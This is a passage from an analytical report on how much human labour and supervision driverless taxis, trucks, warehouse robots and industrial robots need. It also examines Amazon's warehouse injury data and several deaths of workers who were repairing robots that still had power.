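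Neither of the first two cars had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Three crashes show little about how risky remote driving is, because Tesla has not disclosed how often its staff do it. The first two do show that a count of remote staff can be misleading, because each car occupied two people at once, one on board and one remote.

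### Whether requests are becoming rarer

The seven companies that withheld their intervention rates from Markey gave different reasons. Interiano wrote only that the frequency of Aurora's remote assistance "varies". McNamara argued that competitors could use Waymo's figures to judge its engineering progress. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles for transit authorities, said its rate changes too quickly for past results to predict future ones. It added that the industry has no standard way of counting interventions, so the numbers could mislead.

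May Mobility is right that comparisons between companies are hard. Cruise, for example, routinely counted sessions that no person had looked at. But a company's figures can still be compared with its own from a year earlier if it keeps the same definition. McNamara makes this kind of comparison in claiming that Waymo's requests per mile have fallen, but gives no number.

Motional, another driverless car company, says about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. It credits the drop to better lane changes and other avoidance manoeuvres. Its cars have probably become much better at getting around things that block the road.

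The change still doesn't show that Motional's cars need help less often. Suppose they made 100 requests per 1,000 miles in 2022, 90 about static obstacles and 10 about everything else. If obstacle requests then fell to about 0.6 and the others stayed at 10, the total would be about 11, nearly 90% lower. But if obstacle requests fell to 6 and the others rose to 94 because the company had moved onto busier streets, the total would still be 100. Obstacles would account for about 6% of requests in both cases.

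Motional's letter also gives a reason to expect common problems to become rarer. When an agent approves or corrects a planned path, the company can use that decision to train the software, which can benefit every car in the fleet.

A company-wide average could hide progress when a company expands. Suppose a company halves its requests in its old cities from 10 to 5 per 1,000 miles, then opens in new cities where the cars make 15. Once half its miles are in the new cities, its average is back at 10, even though the cars have improved in the old ones. The average could also exaggerate progress if the company grew mainly in places with wide roads and good weather.

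Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time. When they are too busy, it adds people, moves sessions to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Limiting the number of robotaxis is a sensible precaution, but it also means that a company can maintain a high supervision ratio by turning customers away at difficult times, which an annual average would not reveal.

### People outside the remote centre

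Waymo's 70 agents are a small part of its workforce. McNamara wrote that their number "pales in comparison" to the jobs at its local operations, where people repair cars, maintain chargers, guard depots and prepare vehicles for passengers. Each of Koopman's six human roles has both a remote and an on-site version, and the ratio of 43 covers only remote work.

Kaplan and her colleagues' 2023 paper describes who takes over a taxi driver's tasks when the taxi is driverless. Service technicians clean and charge the cars, start up their software and download their data. Remote assistants answer passengers' questions and remind them to fasten their seat belts. Field support agents go to the scene of an incident and talk to the emergency services, and mechanics maintain the sensors as well as the brakes. Some companies also employ dispatchers to spread the cars around the city. Some cities require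 a 24-hour staffed telephone line for the emergency services, which even a company with ten cars would have to provide.

Cleaning affects whether a driverless car saves labour, although it is not strictly supervision. In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a Waymo depot worker who had found human faeces in the back seat, and nastier things too. If each of 3,000 cars needed half an hour of cleaning and charging a day, that would take 10,500 hours of work a week, nearly as much as all the remote agents do. Better driving software would not reduce this work. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, also expects the service to keep needing technicians and operators (Burleigh, 2026).

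The amount of field work does depend on how well the cars drive. Suppose a car needs a crew for an hour and a half once every 1,000 miles. At four million miles a week, crews would work 6,000 hours a week, about half the remote centre's total. If cars needed a crew once every 10,000 miles, that would fall to 600 hours. A company could improve its supervision ratio by having remote agents give up sooner and send a crew, since the ratio doesn't include crew time.

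A service that keeps a safety monitor in each car has at least one person per car, however few people work in its remote centre, so the monitors can outnumber all other staff. According to Electrek, a monitor was present in all 17 of the crashes that Tesla reported between July 2025 and March 2026.

Some passengers may want a staff member on board. For the dissertation *AI Behind the Wheel*, Leah Kaplan surveyed 1,694 people in the Washington area in 2021. On average, they would pay extra for an autonomous vehicle only if it had an attendant. Few of them would have ridden in a driverless taxi by then, so their preferences may have changed.

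Even with all these jobs included, a driverless service probably needs far fewer people than an ordinary taxi company. The 2024 cost model by Kaplan and colleagues draws on rides in working services and interviews with 27 experts, and counts frontline jobs in more detail than earlier work did. In this model, moving work from traditional taxis to robotaxis would cut the number of frontline jobs by 57–76%, and a larger share of the remaining jobs would be better paid. Labour would still be a significant cost, but total operating costs would be lower than a taxi company's.

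The range is wide because the result depends heavily on assumptions about staffing, and it comes from a model rather than a count of employees at Waymo or any other company. But even the lowest estimate, 24 jobs left out of 100, means far more workers than one per 43 cars.

Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2026) explain in *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions* why counting the workers in a single job is misleading. Earlier studies looked at only part of the work, such as driving. They studied a whole taxi service and found that automation changed how companies bundled tasks into jobs throughout the service. They call one pattern "distributing", and the driver's job seems a clear example. Kaplan says in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) that removing the driver splits the work among remote operators, customer support,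 maintenance and incident coordination. If a company moves tasks from one of these groups to another, the first group's ratio of workers to vehicles improves, but the total amount of work stays the same.

Driverless trucks have no passengers to clean up after, but the remote work is similar. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, four days one week and three the next. That averages 42 hours a week, so staffing one seat around the clock takes four people, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Breaks raise the number further. May Mobility's remote agents work for six hours and 55 minutes of each shift of seven hours and 45 minutes, so continuous cover takes about 12% more people than it would without breaks.

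Aurora did not give Markey the number of trucks per specialist, so it is unclear whether trucks need fewer people than taxis. The company has retrained some of its former vehicle operators as remote specialists. D'Agostino, of the University of California, Davis, interviewed 18 experts from industry, labour and government for *Autonomous Trucking Combined with Appropriate Policy Could Increase Job Quality, Road Safety*, and concluded that people will have lasting roles in trucking.

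### The San Francisco power cut

The power cut that stranded Waymo's cars in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 is the best-known case of many vehicles needing help at once. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). A spike in requests created a backlog, and the slow answers added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

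A backlog can grow quickly when many cars need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars request help at the same moment, 70 agents are free, and each answer takes 30 seconds, about the session length that Cruise's figures imply. The agents help 70 cars every half-minute, so they take seven minutes to help the first 980 and then start on the last 20. The average car waits more than three minutes, and may hold up traffic at a junction during that time.

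The total work is modest. At that pace, 70 agents can answer 140 requests a minute, so even if all 7,000 crossings had produced a request, the centre could have answered them in 50 minutes. But the requests arrive together. When every car sends one at once, the last car waits for roughly the number of cars per agent multiplied by the time each answer takes. Having more cars per agent, which is better on ordinary days, therefore makes this wait longer.

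Hiring enough people for such a day would be very expensive. Waymo would need 500 agents in this example to start on every request within 30 seconds, about seven times as many as it had on duty in February. Changing the software is much cheaper. If only one car in ten needed confirmation, the existing 70 agents could start on every request within 30 seconds.

After the power cut, Waymo chose to change the software and began a fleet-wide update to give its cars more information about regional outages, Smart Cities Dive reports. Fewer requests mean fewer human checks on a day when the streets are unusually chaotic. Whether that is wise depends on how often the human agents had been correcting the cars rather than confirming what they were about to do.

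The example optimistically assumes that no other city needs the agents and that every request gets through, although the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. It also assumes that each car can leave as soon as it has an answer. Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone may have had to free them in a particular order. That is hard if remote assistance handles each car separately.

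Field crews would take longer still. Waymo told its cars to pull over and returned them to its depots in waves. If 50 cars needed a visit and ten crews spent half an hour on each, the last car would wait two hours for a crew to arrive. In an earthquake or a flood, stopped cars could block ambulances and fire engines. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings took the incident as evidence that regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance. At the least, a regulator could ask a company how long its cars would wait if a whole city's fleet needed help at once.

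### What the companies could publish

Waymo could largely settle the question about its own fleet with data it already has. McNamara told Markey that the company tracks requests by city and time of day to staff its centres. If Waymo published, for each city, the time agents spent on requests and the hours cars spent on the road, neither parked cars nor new cities would distort the trend.

Companies need to count field visits separately and report the hours that crews spend on them, including contractors and tow-truck drivers. California's new reports on immobilised vehicles should supply some of this data, but only for cars that stop in a traffic lane. Companies would also have to report how many miles they drove with a monitor on board, since a drop in remote staff doesn't show that a fleet needs fewer people if some of them have moved to the passenger seat. For bad days, the longest waits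 matter more than the average.

Trade secrecy is a weaker obstacle than the companies suggest. A company could set its first year's figure to 100 and publish only the changes since then, revealing the trend but not the actual rate. An outside auditor could check the numbers. Waymo let one, TÜV SÜD, spend several days at a remote assistance centre in 2025 examining its training and working practices. Regulators may act before companies volunteer the figures. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote assistance and is preparing legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

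## How much human work warehouse robots need

Waymo has a few thousand cars, while Amazon has more than a million warehouse robots. Most do one fairly easy job, carrying goods across a floor. 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that Amazon has only thousands of arms for picking up products or parcels. The arms need far more human work than the carriers do.

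### Robots that carry shelves

Amazon's robotic warehouses store goods in tall fabric shelving units called pods. The pods stand in a fenced area where normally only robots move. A low robot drives under a pod, lifts it and carries it to a workstation at the edge. A person there picks an ordered item from the pod or stows a new one in it, and the robot takes the pod away. The robots navigate by floor markers.

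People enter the fenced area mainly when something goes wrong. For *As Robots Take Over Warehousing, Workers Pushed to Adapt* (2019), O'Brien interviewed Amanda Taillon, whose job at a Connecticut warehouse was to pick up fallen toys and clear robot traffic jams. She wore a belt that made the nearest robots stop and the others slow down or change route. According to GeekWire, technicians at a warehouse near Austin wear a vest that stops nearby robots by radio and shows a green light to confirm that they have paused.

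With this layout, nobody needs to watch each robot. The floor is marked and mapped, so robots rarely encounter anything ambiguous. The fence keeps people out of their path, and the vest protects technicians who have to go in. Stopping is also safe, because a stationary pod may delay other robots but doesn't block emergency vehicles.

Most of the remaining supervision is field response, and one technician can cover many robots if jams are rare. Suppose each robot needs two minutes of a technician's time once every 100 hours. If technicians can safely be busy half the time, the staffing formula gives N = 0.5 / (0.01 × 1/30), or 1,500 robots per technician. These inputs are illustrative, because O'Brien and GeekWire describe the visits but don't count them.

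A warehouse can need many workers even when its robots need little supervision. The Austin site employs 3,000 people, many of whom do the picking, stowing and packing that the mobile robots can't do. Amazon as a whole employs more than 1.5 million people, according to 凤凰网's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026). Its ratio of robots to employees is therefore almost useless as a measure of supervision. Amazon says that robotics has created more than 700 new job categories, including robotic floor monitors, but that count doesn't show how many people do the monitoring.

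### Arms that stow and pick

An arm at a workstation has a harder job than the robot that brings the pod. One warehouse may hold more than a million different products, and each bin in a pod contains a mixture of them, held in by elastic bands. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon robot that puts new items into these bins. A person checks each item and places it on a conveyor that feeds three robots. The system uses cameras to estimate how much room each bin has, and a separate device pulls the bands aside. The arm then pushes the existing items over with a metal plank and slides the new one in.

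In 100,000 attempts at a working warehouse, the robot succeeded 85.9% of the time. In another 9.3%, it couldn't insert the item but kept hold of it and returned it to the queue for another try. The remaining 4.8% were defects that someone should fix, such as a dropped or damaged item. So about two-thirds of the failures needed no human help.

Most of the defects were drops. These often happen because the arm's sensors don't detect that a space is too tight, especially when the item is thin or soft, so the arm keeps going. People therefore mostly have to deal with failures that the robot didn't detect in time. Item tracking detects the drop afterwards, and usually the item has landed on the floor without injuring anyone.

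These results allow a rough estimate of how many minutes of human work a robot needs per hour. In March 2025 the robots stowed an average of 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor stowed 243. At the success rate above, 224 stows take about 261 attempts and produce 12 or 13 defects. If each defect takes a minute to fix, that is about 13 minutes. Feeding adds 20 minutes per robot, because one person feeds three robots, for a total of about 33. Per item stowed, the robot needs about 40% less human labour than a person stowing by hand. Most of the remaining labour is feeding, which wouldn't shrink if the arm got better at stowing.

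The estimate leaves out repairs, jams and restarts. It also leaves out the people who checked the outcome of all 100,000 attempts, though a mature system might not need them.

Getting an item out of a crowded bin seems to be harder than putting one in. 虎嗅网 summarises a paper by the team behind the picking version of Vulcan, an Amazon robot that can feel what it touches. From January to March 2025, the robot's stations received 6,561 requests, which software had already screened for suitability. The robot attempted 5,157 picks and completed 4,690, which is 91% of its attempts but only 71% of the requests. About 19% of the requests went to people because the robot couldn't deal with the bands on the bin or plan a pick, for example when another product hid the item.

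In these cases nobody comes to help the robot. The software releases the pod, and a mobile robot carries it to a station where a person picks the item as usual. That person needs no special training and may not know that the robot failed. But the pod makes an extra trip, which can add to congestion, so Amazon's researchers want to screen requests more accurately. The robot handled only about 73 requests a day in this early trial, and the rate may have changed since.

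A remote assistant could prevent some of the extra trips by marking the right item or a good place to grip it. Suppose an arm receives 100 requests an hour and passes 19 of them to the assistant, who spends 20 seconds on each. That takes a little over six minutes an hour, so an assistant who is busy half the time can cover four or five arms. The title of *Mixed Reality Outperforms Virtual Reality for Remote Error Resolution in Pick-and-Place Tasks* (2025) suggests that a better display might help the assistant answer faster. Amazon's figures for stowing and picking count failures and work handed back to people, not remote help.

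Some problems need a person on site. During O'Brien's visit to the Connecticut warehouse, a robot arm was stacking crates on a pallet when they began to topple. An employee switched the arm off, found a weakness in the pallet, rearranged the crates and restarted the arm. A remote assistant might have spotted the weak pallet but couldn't have moved the crates.

Robot arms improve with experience. Amazon's Robin arm lifts parcels off a conveyor with suction cups, and *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) describes a model that predicts which picks will succeed. In production tests of more than a million picks each, the learned method succeeded 93.73% of the time and the best conventional one 92.28%, according to 虎嗅网. The learned method therefore failed 19% less often. If every failure needed the same amount of human help, one person could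 cover 23% more arms.

All these success rates come from Amazon's own researchers. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of robots that plan and act with AI, also lists company reports as the evidence on warehouse fleets. Amazon sometimes estimates what share of its products a robot can handle, such as about 65% for the Sparrow arm, but this doesn't measure how often the robot fails with those products.

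### The withdrawal of Blue Jay

In October 2025 Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system of several robotic arms that combined the work of three robotic stations in one. Greenawalt (2025) wrote on the company's website, in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology*, that Blue Jay could already handle about 75% of the item types Amazon stores. Engineers had developed it in just over a year, compared with three years or more for earlier systems, and were testing it at one site in South Carolina.

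On 25 February 2026, Amazon added a note to the announcement saying that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations but would keep using the underlying technology. Heise online's *Amazon takes packing robot Blue Jay out of service*, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon had stopped using the system at the end of January. Business Insider's sources said that Blue Jay was expensive, was too complex to manufacture and had problems in operation. BGR's *Amazon Quietly Abandoned Its Robot Innovation* adds that the company's warehouse priorities had shifted.

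None of these accounts covers how often people had to help the arms. The operating problems may have included frequent stoppages, but a robot can also fail commercially because it costs too much to build. Blue Jay is therefore weak evidence about how much supervision robots need. Despite Blue Jay's withdrawal, Amazon plans to more than double its number of robot arms in 2026, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026).

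### Injuries at robotic warehouses

Robots change the work that people do, so more workers can get injured even if a company supervises every robot perfectly. The best evidence is from Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025). *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* compares annual injury records from 2016 to 2020 at 141 Amazon warehouses, some with robots and some without. Robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones.

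George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* defines severe injuries as those that cause workers to miss days of work, such as broken bones and traumatic falls. Non-severe injuries include sprains, strains and problems from repetitive motion, which often lead to lighter duties but not to time off. The term "non-severe" is slightly misleading, because a worker with a damaged back may be on light duty for weeks.

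The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of three unions, reached a more negative conclusion. It reported 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, over 54% more than at Amazon's other sites. Nicholas Anway, a Harvard law student, quotes the figure in an article on Amazon's robots. An investigation by the news organisation Reveal found that the rate was 50% higher at robotic sites from 2016 to 2019, according to Engadget.

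Amazon reports that in 2022 its robotic sites had 15% fewer recordable injuries (those needing more than basic first aid) and 18% fewer lost-time injuries (those that keep the worker off work) than other sites. GeekWire points out that Amazon didn't disclose how many sites it compared or give the same comparison for earlier years.

### Why the figures disagree

Burtch and colleagues and the unions differ partly because they define serious injuries differently. In the Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025), an injury is serious if the worker misses work or moves to light duty. If the coalition used this definition for 2019 too, its "serious" injuries include many that Burtch and colleagues call non-severe. Peters's *Amazon says rising injury rates are due to generous recuperation time* describes Amazon's objection to the same practice in Reveal's reporting.

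In 2020, by the coalition's count, 11,084 injuries at Amazon led to missed work and 13,905 led to light duty, a split of about 44 to 56. If sites without robots had 100 serious injuries in that proportion, sites with robots, with 40% fewer missed-work injuries and 77% more light-duty injuries, would have about 26 and 99. Serious injuries would therefore rise by roughly a quarter, to 125, even though the worst ones would fall sharply.

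That is still well below 54%. The coalition's figure covers one year and compares average rates at two groups of sites, so it also reflects any other differences between the groups, such as the size of the goods or staff experience.

Different definitions of injury don't explain why Amazon's figures conflict with the findings of Burtch and colleagues. Amazon's recordable injuries include light-duty cases, and only 24% of them led to missed work in 2022. If robots still had the effects that Burtch and colleagues found, robotic sites should have had nearly 50% more recordable injuries than other sites, but Amazon's figures show 15% fewer. Both sources show fewer lost-time injuries at robotic sites, so the conflict is about milder injuries.

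Conditions may have changed between 2020 and 2022. Amazon says it redesigned workstations and used software to put more items between mid-thigh and mid-chest height, where people can reach them with less strain. The choice of sites could matter as much. If many of the sites without robots handled heavy or bulky goods in 2022, robotic sites would look safer even if the robots had no effect. Amazon also began to report 393 sites as courier facilities rather than warehouses in its 2021 data, so two analyses of "warehouses" may cover different sites.

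Both sides have an interest in the answer. The coalition's member unions want to organise Amazon's workers, and Amazon promotes the robots to its staff and the public as a safety measure. Amazon has called the unions' findings flawed and outdated, according to InternetUA. Burtch and colleagues are more independent, but their data end in 2020 and show an association that other differences between the sites might explain.

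### How the pace of work injures people

Candace Dixon, whose case Anway describes, stowed goods at a robotic Amazon warehouse in 2018. Her quota was one item every 11 seconds. In two months she lifted nearly 100,000 items, squatting for heavy ones and climbing a stepladder to reach the top of the pod. She developed bulging discs and chronic pain, which her doctor attributed entirely to the job, although the robots had worked as Amazon designed them to and had never touched her.

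Before Amazon used robots, a picker might walk many miles in a shift. Walking is tiring, but it breaks up the lifting and reaching. Once robots bring the shelves, a company can fill the walking time with more picks. Anway cites New York Times figures that targets rose from around 100 items an hour to between 300 and 400. Over a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks, that is an increase from about 900 repetitions to between about 2,700 and 3,600.

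This would explain why severe injuries fell while milder ones rose. Workers who walk and lift less have fewer chances to fall or drop something heavy, but repeating one movement thousands of times strains the same muscles and joints. In online posts the researchers analysed, workers at robotic sites described the job as less exhausting, but some reported pick rates two to three times as high as at older sites, and some said they burned out or "zoned out".

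Busy periods are a better test because the robots stay the same while the workload rises. Burtch and colleagues found that around events such as Black Friday and Prime Day, sprains and strains increased more at robotic sites than at others, relative to cuts, fractures and bruises. A general rise in all kinds of injury at robotic sites would not explain this difference.

*Failure to Deliver* also reports injury peaks in these weeks. Amazon recorded 1,032 serious injuries in the week of Prime Day in July 2024, up from 770 the week before. The increase alone is weak evidence about pace, since people also work more hours during a sale. But a Senate committee led by Bernie Sanders saw internal Amazon documents in which the injury rate was also highest in peak weeks.

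The committee also learned that injury rates fell in 2020, when Amazon eased its production targets because of Covid precautions. An internal team then recommended reducing the pressure on workers, but managers rejected most of its proposals, according to the coalition's summary. The drop in injuries is consistent with the data from busy periods, but it doesn't prove that easing the targets reduced injuries, because the pandemic changed much else about the work. The committee accused Amazon of putting speed before safety and manipulating its injury data, Michigan Public (2024) reported. Amazon replied that a judge in Washington state had dismissed similar claims after hearing several weeks of evidence.

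If pace is the cause, closer supervision of the robots won't prevent these injuries, because a technician watching the storage area would see the robots working normally. The useful measures are those that help the person at the workstation. George Mason University's article suggests rotating tasks and setting realistic targets.

Better robots could help or harm workers, depending on the quotas Amazon sets. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if robots stowed everything in the top rows, people would no longer need stepladders and would stow 4.5% faster overall. Fewer people would fall off ladders, but if Amazon raised its quotas to match, a person who now stows 243 items an hour would have to stow about 254, nearly all with the same few movements.

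### Injury figures for 2024 and 2025

The coalition's latest data, for 2024, cover all of Amazon's US warehouse and logistics sites. The total injury rate fell from 6.6 per 100 full-time workers in 2020 to 6.0 in 2024. Over the same period, the rate of injuries that caused workers to miss work fell from 2.6 to 1.2, while the rate of injuries that put them on light duty rose from 3.3 to 4.5.

More robots could produce this shift, since it resembles the difference that Burtch and colleagues found between sites. A change in how Amazon treats injured workers could also produce it. If managers give someone with a sprained wrist a desk job instead of a week at home, a lost-time injury becomes a light-duty one, even though the injury is just as bad. Peters reports that in 2020 Amazon itself attributed its rising injury rates to a policy of this kind, the generous time it gave people to recover.

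Amazon's own figures show that recordable injuries at its US warehouses fell by 16% in 2025, while the lost-time rate stayed flat. Over six years, the recordable rate fell by 39% and the lost-time rate by 79%. Strains and sprains still make up more than half of the company's recordable injuries.

These newer figures don't separate robotic sites from the rest, so they don't show whether robots made the work safer. Employers' injury reports for individual sites are public in the United States. If Amazon also published each site's hourly targets and the date it received robots, researchers could extend the 2016–2020 study to the present and separate the effect of the robots from that of the pace of work.

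## When industrial robots and driverless mine trucks hurt workers

At Amazon's robotic warehouses, the extra injuries seem to come from the pace of work rather than from contact with a robot. Factory robots are more directly dangerous, because an arm that moves car parts or unloads a mould can crush anyone within reach. Factories usually keep these robots in fenced cells that stop them when someone enters. Workers still die in these cells, often after going in to fix something.

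### What workers were doing when they died

No official US injury code is specific to robots. Layne, a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), therefore searched the written descriptions in a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to confirm that a robot had played a part. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths in those 26 years, 34 involving fixed robots and seven involving mobile ones.

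In 32 cases, the robot struck or crushed the worker while moving under its own power. The descriptions of 24 deaths mention maintenance, and 17 of those specify the task. In 12 of the 17, the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These are mostly small jobs that get a stopped line moving again.

Some of the other 17 deaths may also have involved maintenance, because many descriptions are too short to tell. Descriptions mention maintenance in eight of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and in 16 of the 22 after that. The later descriptions are also much more likely to name the type of robot, so better record-keeping probably explains much of the increase. The later share, 73%, may therefore be more accurate than the overall 59%.

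Layne believes the search missed some deaths. EHS Today reports that NIOSH researchers had earlier identified at least 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, about 50% more than the search found, over a shorter period. Researchers can evidently get very different totals depending on what they count as a robot.

### Injuries that workers survived

Employers covered by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety agency, must report to it every amputation, lost eye and hospital admission. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), Sanders and colleagues found 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots accounted for 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for the other 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. The researchers recommend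 guards and sensors that can detect a single hand or foot, since a system designed to detect a whole person may miss fingers in a gripper.

The reports cover only 32 of 54 US states and territories, according to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*. Michigan, which ties with Ohio for the most deaths in Layne's count, enforces its own rules and is not covered. Robot accidents are also a tiny part of the total. Employers filed 9,034 severe-injury reports in 2024, according to AIHA's *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026), while Sanders and colleagues found about ten robot accidents a year. But the risk isn't necessarily small for the relatively few people who work next to a robot.

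Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, examined 369 accidents reported in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. They classify 46% as operation, 43% as maintenance and 11% as installation or preparation. This split conflicts with Layne less than it seems to, because their operation category mostly covers abnormal tasks, such as removing an object without properly stopping the robot, checking products, or dealing with an emergency when the robot suddenly moves. Layne counts clearing a jam as maintenance. Under that definition, many of the Korean operation accidents would count as maintenance, leaving few in which a robot hurt someone during undisturbed production.

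Lee and his colleagues attribute 237 of the accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, such as entering a dangerous area. That may be accurate, but it leaves out how often the robot gave people a reason to go in. Workers are tempted to take a shortcut far more often when a robot jams every hour than when it jams once a month.

Many milder injuries have little to do with a moving robot. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) confirmed 1,076 claims after three reviewers read each candidate. About 85% were for medical care with no more than a week off work. Overexertion, for example from lifting robot parts or loading a machine, caused 21% of the claims, and falls and slips caused another 11%. The robot had no power in at least 202 cases.

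### The 1979 death at Ford

Robert Williams was 25 when he died at a Ford plant in Michigan in January 1979, in the first known robot-related death in the United States. The plant kept parts in tall storage racks, and one-ton automatic transfer vehicles fetched them with mechanical arms. Accounts differ on why Williams climbed to the third level. Judge J.B. Sullivan, ruling on Ford's appeal in the resulting court case, wrote that he went in to investigate a malfunction. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, reports that the inventory system had a problem and that Williams had to fetch parts by hand. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* says the robot was too slow. In all three accounts, he was there because the automation wasn't working as it should, while at least one transfer vehicle was still active.

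The robot's arm hit the worker from behind and killed him instantly. The robot kept working, and nobody found his body for half an hour. His family argued in court that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to warn people it was coming. A jury ordered the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, to pay the family $10 million.

No safeguard kept the vehicles still while a person was in the racks. A gate that cuts the power could have done this, as could *lockout*, in which a worker switches off the power and puts a personal padlock on the switch so that nobody can restart the machine until the worker removes the lock.

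A colleague watching Williams could have saved him by shutting the system down before he climbed up. Once he was on the third level, the colleague would have had to notice the arm approaching from behind and stop a one-ton vehicle in time. The half-hour delay suggests that nobody was watching him.

### The restart in March 2018

On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old worker entered a robot cell to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the equipment to check that the problem was gone. The worker watched three robots complete two full cycles without incident. During the third, the worker stepped into one robot's area. The robot came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, a frame that holds parts in place, and a probe on the jig pierced the worker's skull.

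This account comes from The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. Its only source is OSHA's accident record 104653.015. The entry doesn't identify the employer or explain how the worker could reach the pod. A gate or sensor may have failed, the worker may have bypassed one, or the pod may have had none. But the robot had power, and nothing stopped it when a person came within reach.

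Lockout would have protected the worker during the sensor adjustment but not during the test, because the robot had to move. For the test, the worker needed either to watch from outside the fence or to have a control that let the robot move only slowly, and only while someone held the control down.

The worker watching this robot and the operator who had started it were both already paying it some attention. An operator with a clear view and a hand on the stop button might have prevented the death, depending on how long the worker was in the pod before the robot came down. It would have been safer for the operator to run one cycle at a time, each only after seeing the worker outside the pod, because nobody would have needed to react quickly.

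OSHA's *Accident Search Results* page is a poor way to count workers hurt by robots. It lists 20 accidents with the keyword "Robot" between January 2019 and February 2024, nine of them fatal. But one of the nine deaths was from natural causes, and one of the injuries was a finger amputated while removing a tyre from a rim.

The list also omits at least one clear robot accident from the same period. On 5 February 2019, a worker troubleshooting a laser entered a machine and closed its interlocked door, and a robotic arm ruptured the worker's intestines. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* links this case to OSHA record 113677.015, so the agency recorded the injury, but its keyword search doesn't find it.

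### Why repairs set robots moving

A robot that has stopped because of a jam or a faulty sensor may be waiting for a signal to continue. If it still has power, the repair can supply that signal and restart the robot's cycle while the worker is beside it.

In OSHA's *Case Study 2*, opening the cage gate turned the robots off but did not lock out their energy sources. A worker went in to free a jammed robot arm and tripped an electric eye, a sensor that reacts when something breaks a light beam. The robot arm started its cycle, struck the worker's arm and injected it with grease. Entering the cage without lockout was the employer's normal practice.

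A foreman died in a similar accident, which Michigan State University investigated. He was cleaning sensors and handling a sensor connector when the robot moved forward and pushed him into a press. The gate was supposed to open only with a key from the robot's control panel, which would have taken the robot out of automatic mode, but the system was faulty and the gate opened without the key.

Mobile robots can do the same. In 2015, a driverless forklift killed a worker at a water-bottling company in Washington state. According to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, the forklift stopped for obstructions and restarted by itself once someone removed them, unless that person had first pressed the emergency stop. The worker was trying to remove debris when it restarted. Restarting automatically saves time, but it is dangerous for the person clearing the obstruction.

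Sometimes a co-worker restarts a robot while someone is inside its enclosure. On 2 December 2024, an 18-year-old went into a robot enclosure to clean a sensor, and the entrance sensors stopped the robot as they should. A co-worker then reset the machine from the control panel without knowing that anyone was inside, according to SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*. The reset would have had no effect if the 18-year-old had locked the power switch off with a personal padlock.

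Lockout protects workers only if it covers every robot that can reach them. Michigan State University describes a death on a line with several adjacent robot cells. A worker who entered one cell locked out that cell's robot, but the robots in neighbouring cells still had power, and the line relied on programmed doors to separate the cells.

Co-workers were nearby in several of these accidents. In June 2016, Regina Elsea and three co-workers entered a cell at a car-parts factory in Alabama to clear a sensor fault, and the robot started and crushed her. OSHA's rules required the employer to cut the power first. The company, Ajin USA, pleaded guilty in 2020 and had to pay $1.5 million in fines and restitution, according to The Star's *Robot crushes 20-year-old worker to death at car parts supplier's facility* (2023). Michigan State University reports that in another Michigan death, co-workers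 heard the alarm but could not use the robot's handheld controller to move it off the technician. The technician had not put a personal lock on the gate key.

In Japan in 1981, a maintenance worker named Kenji Urada jumped over a robot's safety fence and accidentally set the robot off. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power, but Posch writes that Urada's colleagues didn't know they could stop it that way.

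None of these colleagues stopped the robot in time, but accident reports are a biased sample because they leave out cases where a colleague shouted a warning and the worker stepped back unhurt.

### Robots and overall injury rates

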